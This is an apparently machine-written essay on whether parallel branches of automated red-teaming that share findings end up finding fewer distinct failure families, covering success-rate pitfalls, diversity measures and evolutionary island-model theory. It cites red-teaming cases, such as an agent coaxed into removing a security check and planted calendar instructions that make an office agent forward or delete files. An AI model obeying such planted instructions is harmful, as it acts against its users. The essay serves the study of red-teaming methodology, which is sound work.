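# Whether sharing findings between branches of automated red-teaming narrows the failures it finds

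## Parallel red-teaming and what its branches can share

Red-teaming an AI system means attacking it on purpose to find out how it fails. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Red-teaming by hand is slow because people have to write awkward requests, read the replies and keep notes. Automated red-teaming gives most of this work to software, usually other language models. Because software can run in many copies, a red team can run dozens of attack searches, called branches, against the same system at the same time.

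Branches of an automated red-teaming run can share their findings or work alone. Sharing saves them from rediscovering the same failures, but it may also send every branch to the same weak spot, so that they find more failures while missing most of the system's weaknesses. Few experiments test this directly. Much of the relevant evidence comes from neighbouring problems, such as evolutionary search and teams of coding agents, and whether it applies to red-teaming depends on what the red team is looking for and what counts as sharing.

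### Target, attacker and judge

The target is the system under test. The attacker, often a language model itself, writes inputs for the target. An input can be a single prompt, a long conversation, or a document that the target will read during a task. The judge, which may be a person, a simple program or a third model, decides from the target's behavior whether it failed. A finding is an attack that the judge confirms.

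The usual score is the attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that the judge marks as successful. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRedTeamer*, write it as

ASR = (1/N) × Σ judge(target(pᵢ)),

where p₁ to p_N are the attacks and the judge returns 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. Fifty findings from 200 attacks make a rate of 25%.

This number is less reliable than it looks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the judge is only a proxy for the standard people care about, often a poor one, and that some studies count single tries while others take the best of several. In parallel search, if one branch finds a harmless reply that the judge wrongly scores as a failure and shares it, every branch can go on to collect the same false finding. A rate that counts a goal as reached when any branch reaches it will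 also tend to rise with the number of branches, even if no single attack has improved.

Petri, an open-source tool from the AI developer Anthropic, tests many red-teaming scenarios in parallel. A researcher writes seed instructions in ordinary language, each describing a scenario. For each seed, an auditor model makes a plan and talks to the target, inventing users and tools as needed and rolling the conversation back to try another approach. A judge then scores every transcript on several scales, and the researcher reads the most worrying ones and revises the scenarios. In its pilot, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models and still considered this too few to explore many possible edge cases.

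Volume is the main reason for running so many branches. Another is that language models sample their output at random, so two runs of the same attacker can go different ways.

### Attack families and failure families

A large number of findings can mislead, because neither the count nor the attack success rate shows how many separate flaws a model has. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), a paper from the security firm Dreadnode, describes how one operator with an AI agent ran 674 attacks on Meta's model Llama Scout, in roughly three hours according to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*. The paper reports 573 findings and an attack success rate of 85%. Those findings came from 68 goals, three attack types and five ways of transforming a prompt. That is more than eight findings per goal, so many of them are probably variations on one another.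 The paper also sorts the same 674 attacks into 401 full successes, 20 partial successes and 253 refusals, which would put the rate nearer 62%, even counting the partial successes.

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a failure case, which is one test on which the target goes wrong, from a failure mode, which is a recurring pattern of such cases with a common cause. A failure family corresponds to a failure mode, since it is a group of findings that all expose the same underlying weakness.

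An attack family, by contrast, is a group of attacks that work in the same way, and it need not correspond to a single failure family. Suppose a target checks only the latest message in a conversation for harmful intent. Role-play, translation and slow escalation might all get past it for that reason, which makes three attack families and one failure family. A single attack family, such as role-play, can also exploit different weaknesses at different times.

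In *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), for example, the attacker got a coding agent to make a series of small, routine changes that together removed a security check. A system that stores attacks would keep that exact series, but Mao and colleagues keep the explanation that changes harmless one at a time can jointly remove a safeguard. They collected 117 such explanations in eight families, then wrote one repair per family. In the seven families that occurred on one of their benchmarks, the repairs lowered the attack success rate by 36 points on average.

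Counting failure families is useful in practice because a repair acts on the target's weakness. One fix may cover a hundred findings from the same family, but a finding from a new family reveals another weakness. Separating the weakness from the attacker's move is hard even for people who set out to do it, and some of the eight families have names, such as "fictional reframing", that describe the move more than the weakness.

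Other red-team studies sort their findings by features that are easier to see. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid of attack style (how the attack works) against risk category (what sort of harm the response contains). Neither axis identifies the weakness that let the attack through. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) groups successful attacks into 14 topic clusters and nine tactic families. A more aggressive version of its search produced more successes and 24 topic clusters, but it covered about the same harm categories and its findings were more concentrated in medical and health themes. *X-AgentRed* (2026) counts distinct sequences of attack steps, 998 against 866 for a rival method, and notes that such measures capture "structural diversity, not distinct causal failure mechanisms".

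Breadth is the number of distinct failure families in a set of findings and how evenly the findings are spread across them. Coverage is the share of the target's existing failures, or failure families, that the search has found. A red team can estimate breadth from its own findings, but to calculate coverage it would also have to know how many families remain unfound, which nobody knows for a real target.

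### What "sharing" can mean

Branches share findings when one branch's results influence what another tries next. Systems can do this in very different ways.

Branches can differ in what they share. Mao and colleagues survey what red-team methods keep for reuse and find prompts, archives of attacks, strategies, toolboxes and whole attacking programs. The memory in AutoRedTeamer records how often each combination of attacks has worked and what it cost. Branches can share failures too. The system of Mao and colleagues keeps a record of explanations that the evidence has refuted and uses it to steer later hypotheses toward other mechanisms. Sharing could thus narrow a search by drawing other branches toward successes, or widen it by steering them away from dead ends.

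When branches share results also matters. Petri combines its transcripts at scoring, after the conversations are over. Pooling results then cannot narrow the round that produced them, but it may well shape the next one through the researcher who reads them and rewrites the seeds. Branches that read each other's results during the search can change what they try within minutes.

Parallel systems also differ in which agents can see each other's findings. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, give each team of ten agents its own forum and let nothing pass between teams. This resembles the island models of evolutionary computation, in which subpopulations evolve separately. At the other extreme, a vulnerability hunt in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) put 45 agents on one forum. A red team can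 also route everything through a manager, so that branches learn of each other's results only secondhand.

Finally, the receiver may or may not be able to choose whether to use what is shared. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) sets out one of the more careful protocols, for agents working on puzzles and optimisation tasks. The agents write to a shared log that nobody can erase, and also keep records of the approaches they have adopted, the evidence against them and their scores. Before starting, each agent claims a numbered slot and declares an approach that differs from those already claimed. It may adopt a peer's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and even then it should keep one meaningful variation of its own.

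There is no such room when branches share trained weights. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) has an attacker model write 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. A judge marks the attacks, and Tava updates the model on the results. Because every later attack comes from the updated model, a success in one attempt raises the chance of similar attacks in all later attempts, even though the attempts exchange no messages.

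Being free to ignore messages doesn't always stop agents from converging on the same solution. Nobody assigned work in the teams that Wang, Chen and colleagues studied, and any agent could have taken its own approach. But in one run, after an agent reached a new best score, six of eight teammates submitted the same solution in less than ten minutes.

### Finding the best and finding all

Copying was sensible for those agents. Wang and colleagues chose tasks where a program can score every attempt and "only the best solution matters", such as writing the fastest possible piece of code. They measure the expected best score among N independent samples, where a sample may be one agent or one team. Park and colleagues also judge a team by its best result. On tasks like these, having ten agents refine one good idea is a good use of them.

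A red team usually wants something different. Let sᵢ be the best score that branch i reaches and Fᵢ the set of failure families it finds. With k branches, an optimiser wants a high value of

max(s₁, …, s_k),

and a red team wants a large value of

|F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ … ∪ F_k|,

the number of families that at least one branch has found. If every branch drops its own work and copies the leader, the maximum loses nothing. The union shrinks to whatever the leader had. A gain in best score is therefore no evidence of breadth, and an experiment that records only the best score cannot show whether breadth went up or down.

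Even when runs share nothing, an attacker can succeed often while trying only a narrow range of attacks. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) ran AI attackers 400 times against one deliberately weak set-up. The most reliable model, Gemini Flash-Lite, fully exploited it in 85% of its runs. However, it favoured the web service as its way in and never reused stolen credentials on another service, so it may miss attacks that cross from one service to the next. Defenders need to know about those attacks too, because an intruder needs only one way in.

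The optimiser's aim of finding the best attack is still useful when a red team wants to know whether anyone can break a particular safeguard at all, or how bad the worst outcome could be. Sharing might also expose failures that no branch could find alone, because finding them takes two pieces of knowledge held by different branches. Mao and colleagues found that attacks built from two linked explanations had higher success rates than attacks using one explanation at a time on two benchmarks, by 4.44 and 6.12 points, but a lower rate on a third, by 7.14 points. These success rates don't show whether any of the combined attacks exposed a new weakness.

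### An invented example

Suppose a target has ten failure families, A to J, and four branches each make 100 attacks on it.

When the branches work alone, the first finds families A, B and C, the second finds A, D and E, the third finds B and F, and the fourth finds C, G and H. Some of this work is wasted, because A, B and C are each found twice.

If the branches share findings, the first branch posts A after finding it early. A is easy to vary, so the other three switch to it. They keep a few findings from B and D that any of the four branches made along the way.

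| | Findings without sharing | Findings with sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Family A | 20 | 148 |
| Family B | 11 | 8 |
| Family C | 7 | 0 |
| Family D | 7 | 4 |
| Family E | 3 | 0 |
| Family F | 9 | 0 |
| Family G | 8 | 0 |
| Family H | 5 | 0 |
| Families I and J | 0 | 0 |
| All findings | 70 | 160 |
| Attack success rate | 17.5% | 40% |
| Families found | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Sharing has more than doubled the red team's performance by the usual score. The best single attack has probably improved too, because four branches refined the same idea. But 148 of the 160 findings are instances of the same weakness. If the developer repaired everything in the report, seven families would remain in the target, compared with two after the run without sharing.

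Which run looks better depends on how much weight repeated findings get. Huang and colleagues suggest an objective that adds up the findings across families but counts at most m from each: Σ min(n_k, m), where n_k is the number of findings in family k. With a cap of five per family, the run without sharing scores 38 and the run with sharing scores 14. Sharing scores higher only if the cap is above 58, and it is hard to see why anyone would need that many examples of one weakness.

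The example shows that this can happen, but not how often. A small change to the scoring would reverse the result. If the branches kept the common log but got no credit for a finding from a family already on it, branches two to four would have reason to treat A as already covered. They could then spend the effort that had gone into rediscovering A, B and C on looking for I and J.

### Three causes of narrow findings

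If a real red team shares its findings and nearly all of them belong to one family, sharing is an obvious possible cause, but two other causes could produce the same result.

One reason branches may find the same failures without communicating is that they run on the same model. In one of Anthropic's experiments with groups of agents, 30 agents had to build a game together and all started at the same time. Eighteen picked the same name for their first line of work on the code. Those agents had a forum, so messages between them might partly explain the match. A writing exercise gives clearer evidence. Several agents, in several runs, gave their first story the same title although nobody had suggested a subject, and messages within one run cannot explain a match across runs. If attackers behave like this, twenty branches that never communicate may still open with the same attack and find the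 same weakness.

Another possible cause of narrowing is a reward for success alone. Suppose an attacker has a familiar attack that works eight times in ten and an untried idea that works one time in twenty. If every success gets the same reward, the familiar attack earns sixteen times as much reward per attempt on average, and the attacker has no reason to switch. Tava trained attackers on this kind of reward in three runs. By the end, the spread of attacks on the same request, measured by the distance between numerical representations of their meaning, had fallen to 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 of its original value, while success on the first try rose by at least 58 percentage points in each run. This is consistent with the reward causing the narrowing but doesn't prove it, because no comparison group was trained on a different reward. The result also concerns the variety of attacks, which may not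 track the variety of failures.

Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute large teams' convergence on one solution to agents copying one another. In the forum posts they analysed, agents agreed with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed.

To separate the three causes, an experiment has to change one and hold the others fixed. If branches that work alone already concentrate on a few families of failure, sharing cannot be the only cause. If rewarding new kinds of failure spreads the branches out while sharing stays the same, the reward was at least part of the cause. Narrowing can be attributed to sharing only if the same model, with the same reward and number of attacks, finds fewer families with sharing than without. The causes may also compound one another, since branches that earn nothing for novelty are the most likely to follow a posted success, and copies of one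 model are likely to respond to it in the same way.

Comparisons between whole red-team systems rarely keep these things fixed, and the choice of model alone can change results substantially. Mao and colleagues first ran their system with stronger attacker models than most of its rivals used. Against one target, it scored 85.56% on one benchmark, compared with 70% for the best rival. When they reran it with the rivals' model, both systems scored 70%. Their system still led on the other two benchmarks, by about eleven points on one and one point on the other.

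## How to measure whether findings are narrow

An experiment that holds the model, the reward and the number of attacks fixed still needs a measure of breadth. Red-team studies use several, and two of them can lead to opposite conclusions about the same findings. Some count findings by family, which requires sorting them first. Others skip this step by comparing the text of the attacks, but an attack's wording is only indirect evidence of the weakness it exploits.

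### Counting families

The simplest measure is the number of families with at least one finding, but it ignores how evenly the findings are spread across families. Suppose two runs each produce 100 findings in ten families. The first has ten findings in each family, while the second has 91 in one family and one in each of the other nine. Both runs score ten, even though the second found mostly one kind of failure. The second run's score is also unreliable, because nine of its families are counted on the basis of a single verdict each, and one wrong verdict by the judge would change the total.

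Shannon entropy does take evenness into account. With pᵢ as the share of the findings in family i, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

In the even run, every share is 0.1, so H = ln 10 ≈ 2.30. In the lopsided run, the large family contributes about 0.086 and the nine single findings together contribute about 0.414, so H ≈ 0.50.

An entropy of 0.50 means little to most readers, but its exponential is easier to interpret. *The Vendi Score* (2022) notes that the exponential of the entropy is one of ecologists' main definitions of diversity. Applied to findings, exp(H) is the effective number of families. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) explains that a system that scores h is as diverse as one with h equally common species. The even run has an effective number of 10 and the lopsided run about 1.65. For the four invented branches that searched for families A to J, the effective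 number is about 7.0 without sharing and 1.4 with it.

| | Even run | Lopsided run |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per family | 10 in each of ten | 91 in one, 1 in each of nine |
| Number of families | 10 | 10 |
| Entropy H | 2.30 | 0.50 |
| Effective number exp(H) | 10 | 1.65 |
| Chance that two random findings differ in family | 0.91 | 0.17 |

The last row is the Gini–Simpson index, 1 − Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1)), where nᵢ is the number of findings in family i and N is the total. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports it alongside entropy because entropy is more sensitive to rare families, while Gini–Simpson mostly reflects the few largest.

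He and colleagues also divide H by ln K, where K is the number of categories, to get a score between 0 and 1. This score depends on the list of categories as well as on the findings. The even run scores 1 if the list contains only its ten families, but 0.77 if the list also includes ten that neither run hit.

"Effective number" also has more than one formula, so a study has to report which it used. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) computes it in three ways for the same 73 website designs. It gets 6 and 8 by sorting the sites into types, and 12 by comparing the sites directly.

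All the family-based measures treat any two families as equally different, so they count two kinds of role-play as being as different from each other as role-play is from a corrupted file. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) makes this point about the ecological indices that these measures come from.

### Distances between attacks

Measures of distance avoid the sorting. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The cosine of two such lists is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. For n attacks with embeddings e₁ to eₙ, the mean pairwise distance is

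D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)),

with the sum running over every pair.

This average rises little once a set contains many families of attacks. Suppose, as a simplification, that attacks in the same family have identical embeddings and attacks in different families have a cosine of 0. Then D is the chance that two attacks come from different families. In a large set, D is about 0.90 for ten equally sized families and 0.95 for twenty, so doubling the number of families raises D by only about 0.05.

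Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested whether 21 embedding-based measures could rank collections of 10,000 items in the correct order of diversity. They varied one property at a time: the number of categories, how evenly the items filled them, or how far apart the categories were. Mean pairwise distance did fairly well on simulated data, but on sentences from Wikipedia its average correlation with the correct order fell to roughly half. Its performance also changed with the embedding model, and they advise, "Do not use Mean Pairwise Distance."

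The Vendi score is one alternative that did better. It measures the effective number of distinct texts without grouping them into families. For n texts, it is exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of pairwise similarities divided by n. It ranges from 1, when all the texts are identical, to n, when they are completely dissimilar. Faults in the embeddings still affect the score, because the similarities are computed from them.

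Attack diversity retention (ADR) turns mean distance into a before-and-after comparison. Tava defined it for attackers in training. Let d_b(0) be the mean distance between the untrained attacker's attacks for harmful request b, and d_b(u) the same quantity after u updates. Then

ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0),

where both sums run over the requests. An attacker that keeps all its spread scores 1, and one that loses a quarter scores 0.75, which Tava set in advance as the threshold for reduced diversity. An experiment on sharing could use the same ratio, with the spread of branches that work alone in the denominator.

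ADR has three limitations as a measure of narrow findings. It includes every valid attack, successful or not, so it describes what the attacker tries rather than what it finds. It compares attacks only within one request, so an attacker that reuses the same eight templates for every request could score 1. It also doesn't show how successes are divided among attack families. Two of Tava's runs ended with ADRs of 0.64 and 0.62, but by automated labels the largest attack family accounted for 79% of the successes in one and 32% in the other.

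The near-duplicate rate measures repetition directly. One version is the share of attacks whose cosine similarity to at least one other attack exceeds a cutoff. Tava counts two attacks on the same request as near-duplicates if their similarity is above 0.95. The rate is easy to explain and detects plain copying, but Tava notes that paraphrases of one template can fall below the cutoff. For example, the 91 findings in the lopsided run could have a near-duplicate rate of zero if they were all worded differently.

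### Effects of goal and length

An attack's text contains both its goal and its method, and the goal affects the embedding much more. In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model combine 50 harmful goals with strategies from two published lists, then compared the resulting prompts using two embedding models. With one list and one model, prompts with the same goal and strategy had a mean cosine similarity of 0.717. Changing only the strategy lowered it to 0.649, and changing only the goal lowered it to 0.347. Across all four combinations of list and model, a new goal changed the cosine similarity two to five times as much as a new strategy did.

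A red team that tries one trick on fifty topics can therefore look more varied than one that tries many tricks on one topic. The problem is worst when a study pools attacks on different goals. With ten goals and ten attacks on each, about nine in ten pairs of attacks have different goals, so the average over all pairs mostly reflects differences in topic.

Song and colleagues also recomputed the distances after removing the part of each embedding that identified the goal. Among ten attackers tested on one benchmark, one fell from second place to eighth. Their own attacker rose from a tie for fifth to first, a result that calls for some caution because they had trained it with a reward for distance after a similar removal. Since goals can affect the rankings this much, comparing embeddings from runs with and without sharing is fair only if both runs attack the same goals in the same proportions.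 Even the corrected distance doesn't show which strategies an attacker used, so Song and colleagues counted the strategies in successful attacks using a separate dictionary of 397 strategies.

Length causes a similar problem, because longer texts can look more alike even when their authors and topics stay the same. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. Between ten words and 150, the mean cosine similarity rose from 0.904 to 0.968 under one embedding model and from 0.452 to 0.612 under another, BGE. The third model they tested showed no steady trend.

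This matters for ADR because Tava used a larger model from the BGE series, and the attacks grew to 1.16 to 2.07 times their original length during training. When Tava compared only pairs of similar length, the final ADR values rose by 0.07 to 0.09 but stayed below 1. In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava also concludes that length explains only part of the decline.

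Branches that read one another's results might well write longer attacks, and an embedding measure could then show a narrowing that is partly an effect of length. Liu and Shu offer a simple check, which is to replace every text with a random one of about the same length from the pooled data and compute the measure again. Any difference between groups that remains must come from length, because the replacement removes everything else that distinguished them. In their data, the replacements reproduced 81% of an apparent difference between conservative and liberal commenters. But correcting for length alone may not be enough. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) attributes most of the crowding among the embeddings of long texts to changes of subject within them, and a long conversation with a target may change subject often.

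### Equal budgets and equal numbers of findings

Longer searches usually find more families, so two runs need the same budget for a fair comparison of breadth. It isn't always obvious what the budget should count, because branches that share findings also use tokens to read and write messages, and may use more tokens for the same number of attacks. The length of the run can also change which method comes out ahead. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) compares tools that feed software many inputs to make it crash. On one program, the tool AFLFast had found a median of four crashes after six hours, and its rival AFL had found none. After 24 hours, AFL had a median of 14 and AFLFast had eight. Plotting the number of families found throughout the run is therefore safer than comparing only the final totals.

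Equal budgets still leave unequal numbers of findings if sharing raises the success rate. A larger set has more chances to include a rare family, so its family count can be higher even if its findings are more concentrated. Rarefaction, a method from ecology, corrects for this by drawing random subsets from the larger set, each the size of the smaller set, and averaging the number of families in them. There is also an exact formula. For a draw of m findings from N, the expected number of families is

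E(m) = Σ [1 − C(N − nᵢ, m) / C(N, m)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that the draw misses family i altogether.

Suppose two runs each make 1,000 attacks. The run without sharing has 40 findings, five in each of eight families. The run with sharing has 400 findings, 340 in one family and six in each of ten others. The run with sharing therefore covers more families in total, 11 compared with eight. But in a random draw of 40 of its 400 findings, the large family is practically certain to appear and each small one has a 47% chance. The expected number of families in the draw is 1 + 10 × 0.47, or about 5.7, which is fewer than the eight found without sharing.

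Both comparisons are correct, but they measure different things. The run with sharing found three more families for the same number of attacks, so a developer who wants to find as many weaknesses as possible should prefer it. Its findings are still narrower, because the next one read at random is more likely to repeat a failure already seen. A study needs to report both the raw count, which shows the gain in families, and the rarefied figure, which shows the concentration.

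Song and colleagues used rarefaction for their strategy counts. They shuffled each attacker's successful attacks 80 times, averaged the number of distinct strategies after each additional success, and compared attackers at the same number of successes. *One Tool, One Taste?* points out that resampling the same item twice makes a set look less diverse than it is, so rarefaction has to draw without replacement. Shuffling discards the order of discovery, so a rarefaction curve does not show how fast a run found its families. Rarefaction can only estimate how many families a smaller set would contain, so estimating how many have not been found takes other methods, such as Good–Turing estimation and capture–recapture.

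### Choosing the families

How varied the findings look depends on how the analyst sorts them. He et al. sorted the vulnerabilities found by four attacker models both by method of attack and by consequence. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the most even spread of methods, with a normalised entropy of 0.794, but came third for consequences, with 0.770. Gemini-3.7-Flash came second for methods and first for consequences. Findings can also be varied in topic but not in wording, or the reverse. *RedTopic* (2025) observes that methods built around topics often reuse fixed templates, while methods without set topics tend to cover few topics.

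How finely a taxonomy divides the findings can reverse which of two runs looks narrower, even when everyone agrees on what to sort by. Suppose run P has 25 findings in each of four broad families, all of one subtype within each family. Run Q has 50 findings in each of two broad families, divided equally among five subtypes per family. The effective number of broad families is 4 for P and 2 for Q, but the effective number of subtypes is 4 for P and 10 for Q.

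P has exposed more weaknesses if one repair closes a whole broad family, but Q has exposed more if each subtype needs its own repair. Song and colleagues used a list of seven strategies in training and the dictionary of 397 for evaluation, without merging similar entries. A count of distinct strategies under one list is a poor guide to the count under the other.

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* examined how well automatic labels match real faults in software. Researchers took 57,142 inputs that crashed an old version of a program and ran each one on 812 versions of the code. If a fix stopped an input from causing a crash, they assigned that input to the bug the fix had removed, which gave nine bugs. A common shortcut, the stack hash, labels a crash by the last few functions the program had called. It produced 595 labels for those nine bugs, and one bug accounted for 362 of them. Different bugs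 also shared labels, with 14 of another bug's 15 labels appearing with other bugs too. The errors affected comparisons between tools. AFLFast produced many more supposedly unique crashes than AFL but found only slightly more bugs per run, and that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Changing the number of functions in the label changes how fine the categories are, and no setting works for every bug. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) describes tools that give each crash both a coarse label and a fine one. A red team could likewise report breadth under both coarse and fine categories. If findings look narrower with sharing under both, the result probably doesn't depend on the choice of categories. It would also help to set the categories before the runs and to sort the findings without knowing which run each came from.

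Sorting findings by the repair that stops them would be better still, though it is harder with an AI system. Retraining a model to fix one weakness also changes other behavior, so an attack may stop working for an unrelated reason. Repairs to a filter or a tool's permissions are easier to interpret.

Without repairs to test attacks against, the variety of attacks is a poor guide to the variety of weaknesses, because several attack families can exploit the same weakness. Attack variety is also easy to fake. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports that attackers can earn rewards for diversity by rewording a few strategies. Embedding measures can overstate variety too. Wang and colleagues warn that spreading attacks out in an embedding does not necessarily vary their style or risk category, the two axes of the paper's grid.

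It is just as possible to make the opposite error and count two different failures as one because their embeddings are similar. For example, an office agent might follow instructions planted in calendar entries. One entry tells it to forward a file, and another, identical except for the verb, tells it to delete the file. The first works because the mail tool accepts any recipient, and the second because deletion needs no confirmation. The entries' embeddings would be almost the same, but fixing one vulnerability would not fix the other. A red team that discards near-duplicates before sorting its findings would lose one of the two.

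## What theory predicts about sharing between separate searches

Decades before anyone red-teamed a language model, researchers in evolutionary computation were running searches in parallel and studying how much they should exchange. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions. In each generation it makes altered copies of some candidates, scores them and keeps the better ones. For a red team, the candidates would be attacks and the score would come from the judge.

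Theorists have derived formulas for how fast a successful candidate spreads in these algorithms, and have proved that sharing helps on some problems and hurts on others. Most of this work is about searching for one best solution. Red teams usually want more than that, so the results need some adapting.

### The island model

An island model splits the population into subpopulations, called islands, which correspond to branches. Sudholt (2018) describes the basic procedure in *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms*. Each island evolves separately for a fixed number of generations, called the migration interval τ. It then exchanges copies of some candidates with its neighbours, selects its next population from the residents and the arrivals, and resumes evolving separately.

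The designer has to choose the migration interval, the number of migrants and the topology, which determines which islands exchange solutions. Some algorithms migrate with probability 1/τ in each generation instead of every τ generations. *General Upper Bounds on the Running Time of Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms* (2012) treats the two as similar, except that a fixed interval makes the spread of solutions less variable and keeps the islands in step. In a complete graph every island sends to every other, while in a ring each sends only to the islands beside it. The diameter of a topology is the number of steps between its two most distant islands. For ten islands it is 1 in a complete graph, 5 in a two-way ring and 9 in a one-way ring.

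The designer also has to decide which candidates migrate and which ones they replace. If the best candidates on each island migrate and replace the worst on another, a successful type spreads quickly, because it is certain to migrate and never replaces its own copies. If migrants are chosen at random, a type that makes up 3% of an island has only a 3% chance of being any given migrant.

Replacement is important to the comparison with red-teaming. An arrival in an island model replaces something the island already had. A message on a shared forum has the same effect only if the agent that reads it drops its own line of work.

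### How one successful type takes over

Selection alone can fill a population with copies of one candidate. In tournament selection, the algorithm draws s candidates at random, copies the best of them into the next generation, and repeats this until the next generation is full. Let Q be the share of the population that does not belong to the best type. A place goes to one of these inferior candidates only if all s candidates drawn are inferior, so Q becomes Qˢ in the next generation. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, start with a single copy of the best type among n candidates and ask when all but one of the candidates will belong to it. Their estimate of this takeover time, in generations, is

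t* ≈ (ln n + ln ln n) / ln s.

For a population of 1,000 and tournaments of two, this gives (6.91 + 1.93) / 0.69, or about 13 generations. The best type spreads slowly at first and then very fast, reaching about 3% of the population after five generations, 23% after eight, 64% after ten and 98% after twelve. Tournaments of four would halve the takeover time.

If the same 1,000 candidates are split into ten islands of 100, arranged in a two-way ring with migration every 50 generations, the formula gives about nine generations for the best type to fill the island where it arose. It reaches the two neighbouring islands at generation 50, the next two at generation 100, and the island on the far side of the ring at generation 250. It fills that last island about nine generations later, so the whole takeover lasts roughly 260 generations, compared with 13 for the undivided population. This assumes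 that a copy leaves at every migration and survives on arrival. With the same interval and a complete graph, in which every island sends migrants to every other, the takeover would be over by about generation 59.

Alba and Luque simulated this kind of spread in *Growth Curves and Takeover Time in Distributed Evolutionary Algorithms*. They used eight islands of 512 candidates in a one-way ring, placed one best candidate on a random island, and averaged 100 runs for each of seven migration intervals between 1 and 64 generations. When migration was frequent, the best candidate spread much as it would in one undivided population, but when migration was rare, its share rose in steps, levelling off after each island filled up and rising again at the next migration.

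Takeover is harmless if the winner is the best possible solution and no other is wanted. Sudholt defines premature convergence as the collapse of a population to identical or very similar candidates before the search has properly explored the space. For a red team that wants to find every failure family, takeover by any single type is premature while other families remain unfound. Goldberg and Deb connect premature convergence with fast growth. Their example is Genitor, an algorithm that always discards the worst candidate, so its best type multiplies at least 2.7-fold per generation early on, compared with twofold in tournaments of two. They speculate that this is why Genitor's designer turned to large populations and to several populations at once.

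The formula leaves out the discovery of new candidates, as Goldberg and Deb stress, so it shows how quickly variety disappears if nothing replenishes it. Every island in the example has only one type left after about nine generations, whether or not it receives a migrant, so the ring keeps up to ten types for a while, not a thousand. Unlike an evolutionary algorithm, a red team normally logs every finding. Takeover therefore cannot remove a family that is already in the log, but it does leave the team searching for little besides the winning family in later rounds. In the ring, the average island has 125 generations before the winner arrives, and the benefit of separation is what the island discovers in that time.

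### Migration without selection

Population geneticists have an older formula for how much exchange it takes to make subpopulations alike. *Covariance of pairwise differences on a multi-species coalescent tree* credits its first derivation to the geneticist Sewall Wright. In its usual form it is

F_ST ≈ 1 / (1 + 4Nm),

where N is the number of individuals in each subpopulation and m is the fraction of them that are new migrants in each generation. F_ST measures how different the subpopulations are, from 0 when they are thoroughly mixed to 1 when they have no variation in common. *Genetic diversity and genetic structure of the Siberian roe deer* uses the relation in reverse, to estimate migration between populations of deer from their DNA.

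Nm is the number of migrants per generation. F_ST is about 0.71 at one migrant every ten generations (Nm = 0.1), 0.20 at one per generation, and 0.02 at ten per generation. For a given number of migrants, the size of the subpopulation doesn't affect F_ST, because chance changes a large population more slowly, so a smaller proportion of newcomers is enough to keep it similar to the others. The 4 in the formula applies to organisms with two copies of each gene. Candidates in a search usually have one, which makes it a 2 and raises F_ST at one migrant per generation to 0.33, but a little exchange still greatly reduces the differences between subpopulations.

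However, Wright's model assumes no selection, and a search selects by design. *Sex-Specific Genetic Structure and Social Organization in Central Asia* lists this assumption along with negligible mutation, subpopulations of equal size that all exchange members through one common pool, and enough time to reach equilibrium. Suppose each island in the ring of ten receives one migrant from each neighbour every 50 generations. Then Nm is 0.04 and the formula gives 0.86, which is close to complete separation. Yet with the same migration, a fitter type would fill all ten islands in about 260 generations. A neutral migrant's descendants usually die out, whereas a fitter migrant's descendants double every generation at first.

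Meng, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Island Model based on Spectral Clustering in Genetic Algorithm*, give this as the reason islands so often end up with similar populations. To keep the searches apart, they propose periodically pooling all the candidates and sorting them into new islands by similarity. Because every island has limited room, large groups lose members and small groups get space to grow. Their algorithm did better than ring, star and fully connected islands on three standard optimisation problems.

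Selection can also leave subpopulations more different than the neutral formula suggests. *FST and genetic diversity in an island model with background selection* treats the constant removal of harmful variants as a reduction in the effective size of each subpopulation, and a smaller N means a higher F_ST. Feder, Pennings and colleagues point out that very high migration may not immediately remove the differences between populations that are still adapting. Wright's formula is therefore a guide to how little exchange is enough to mix variation that doesn't affect success. The takeover calculation is more relevant for successful attacks.

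### Problems on which rare migration wins

Sudholt's survey covers runtime analysis, which replaces such estimates with proofs about how many steps an algorithm needs on a given problem. In one such analysis, Jörg Lässig and Sudholt constructed a problem on which occasional sharing succeeds but full mixing and full isolation both fail.

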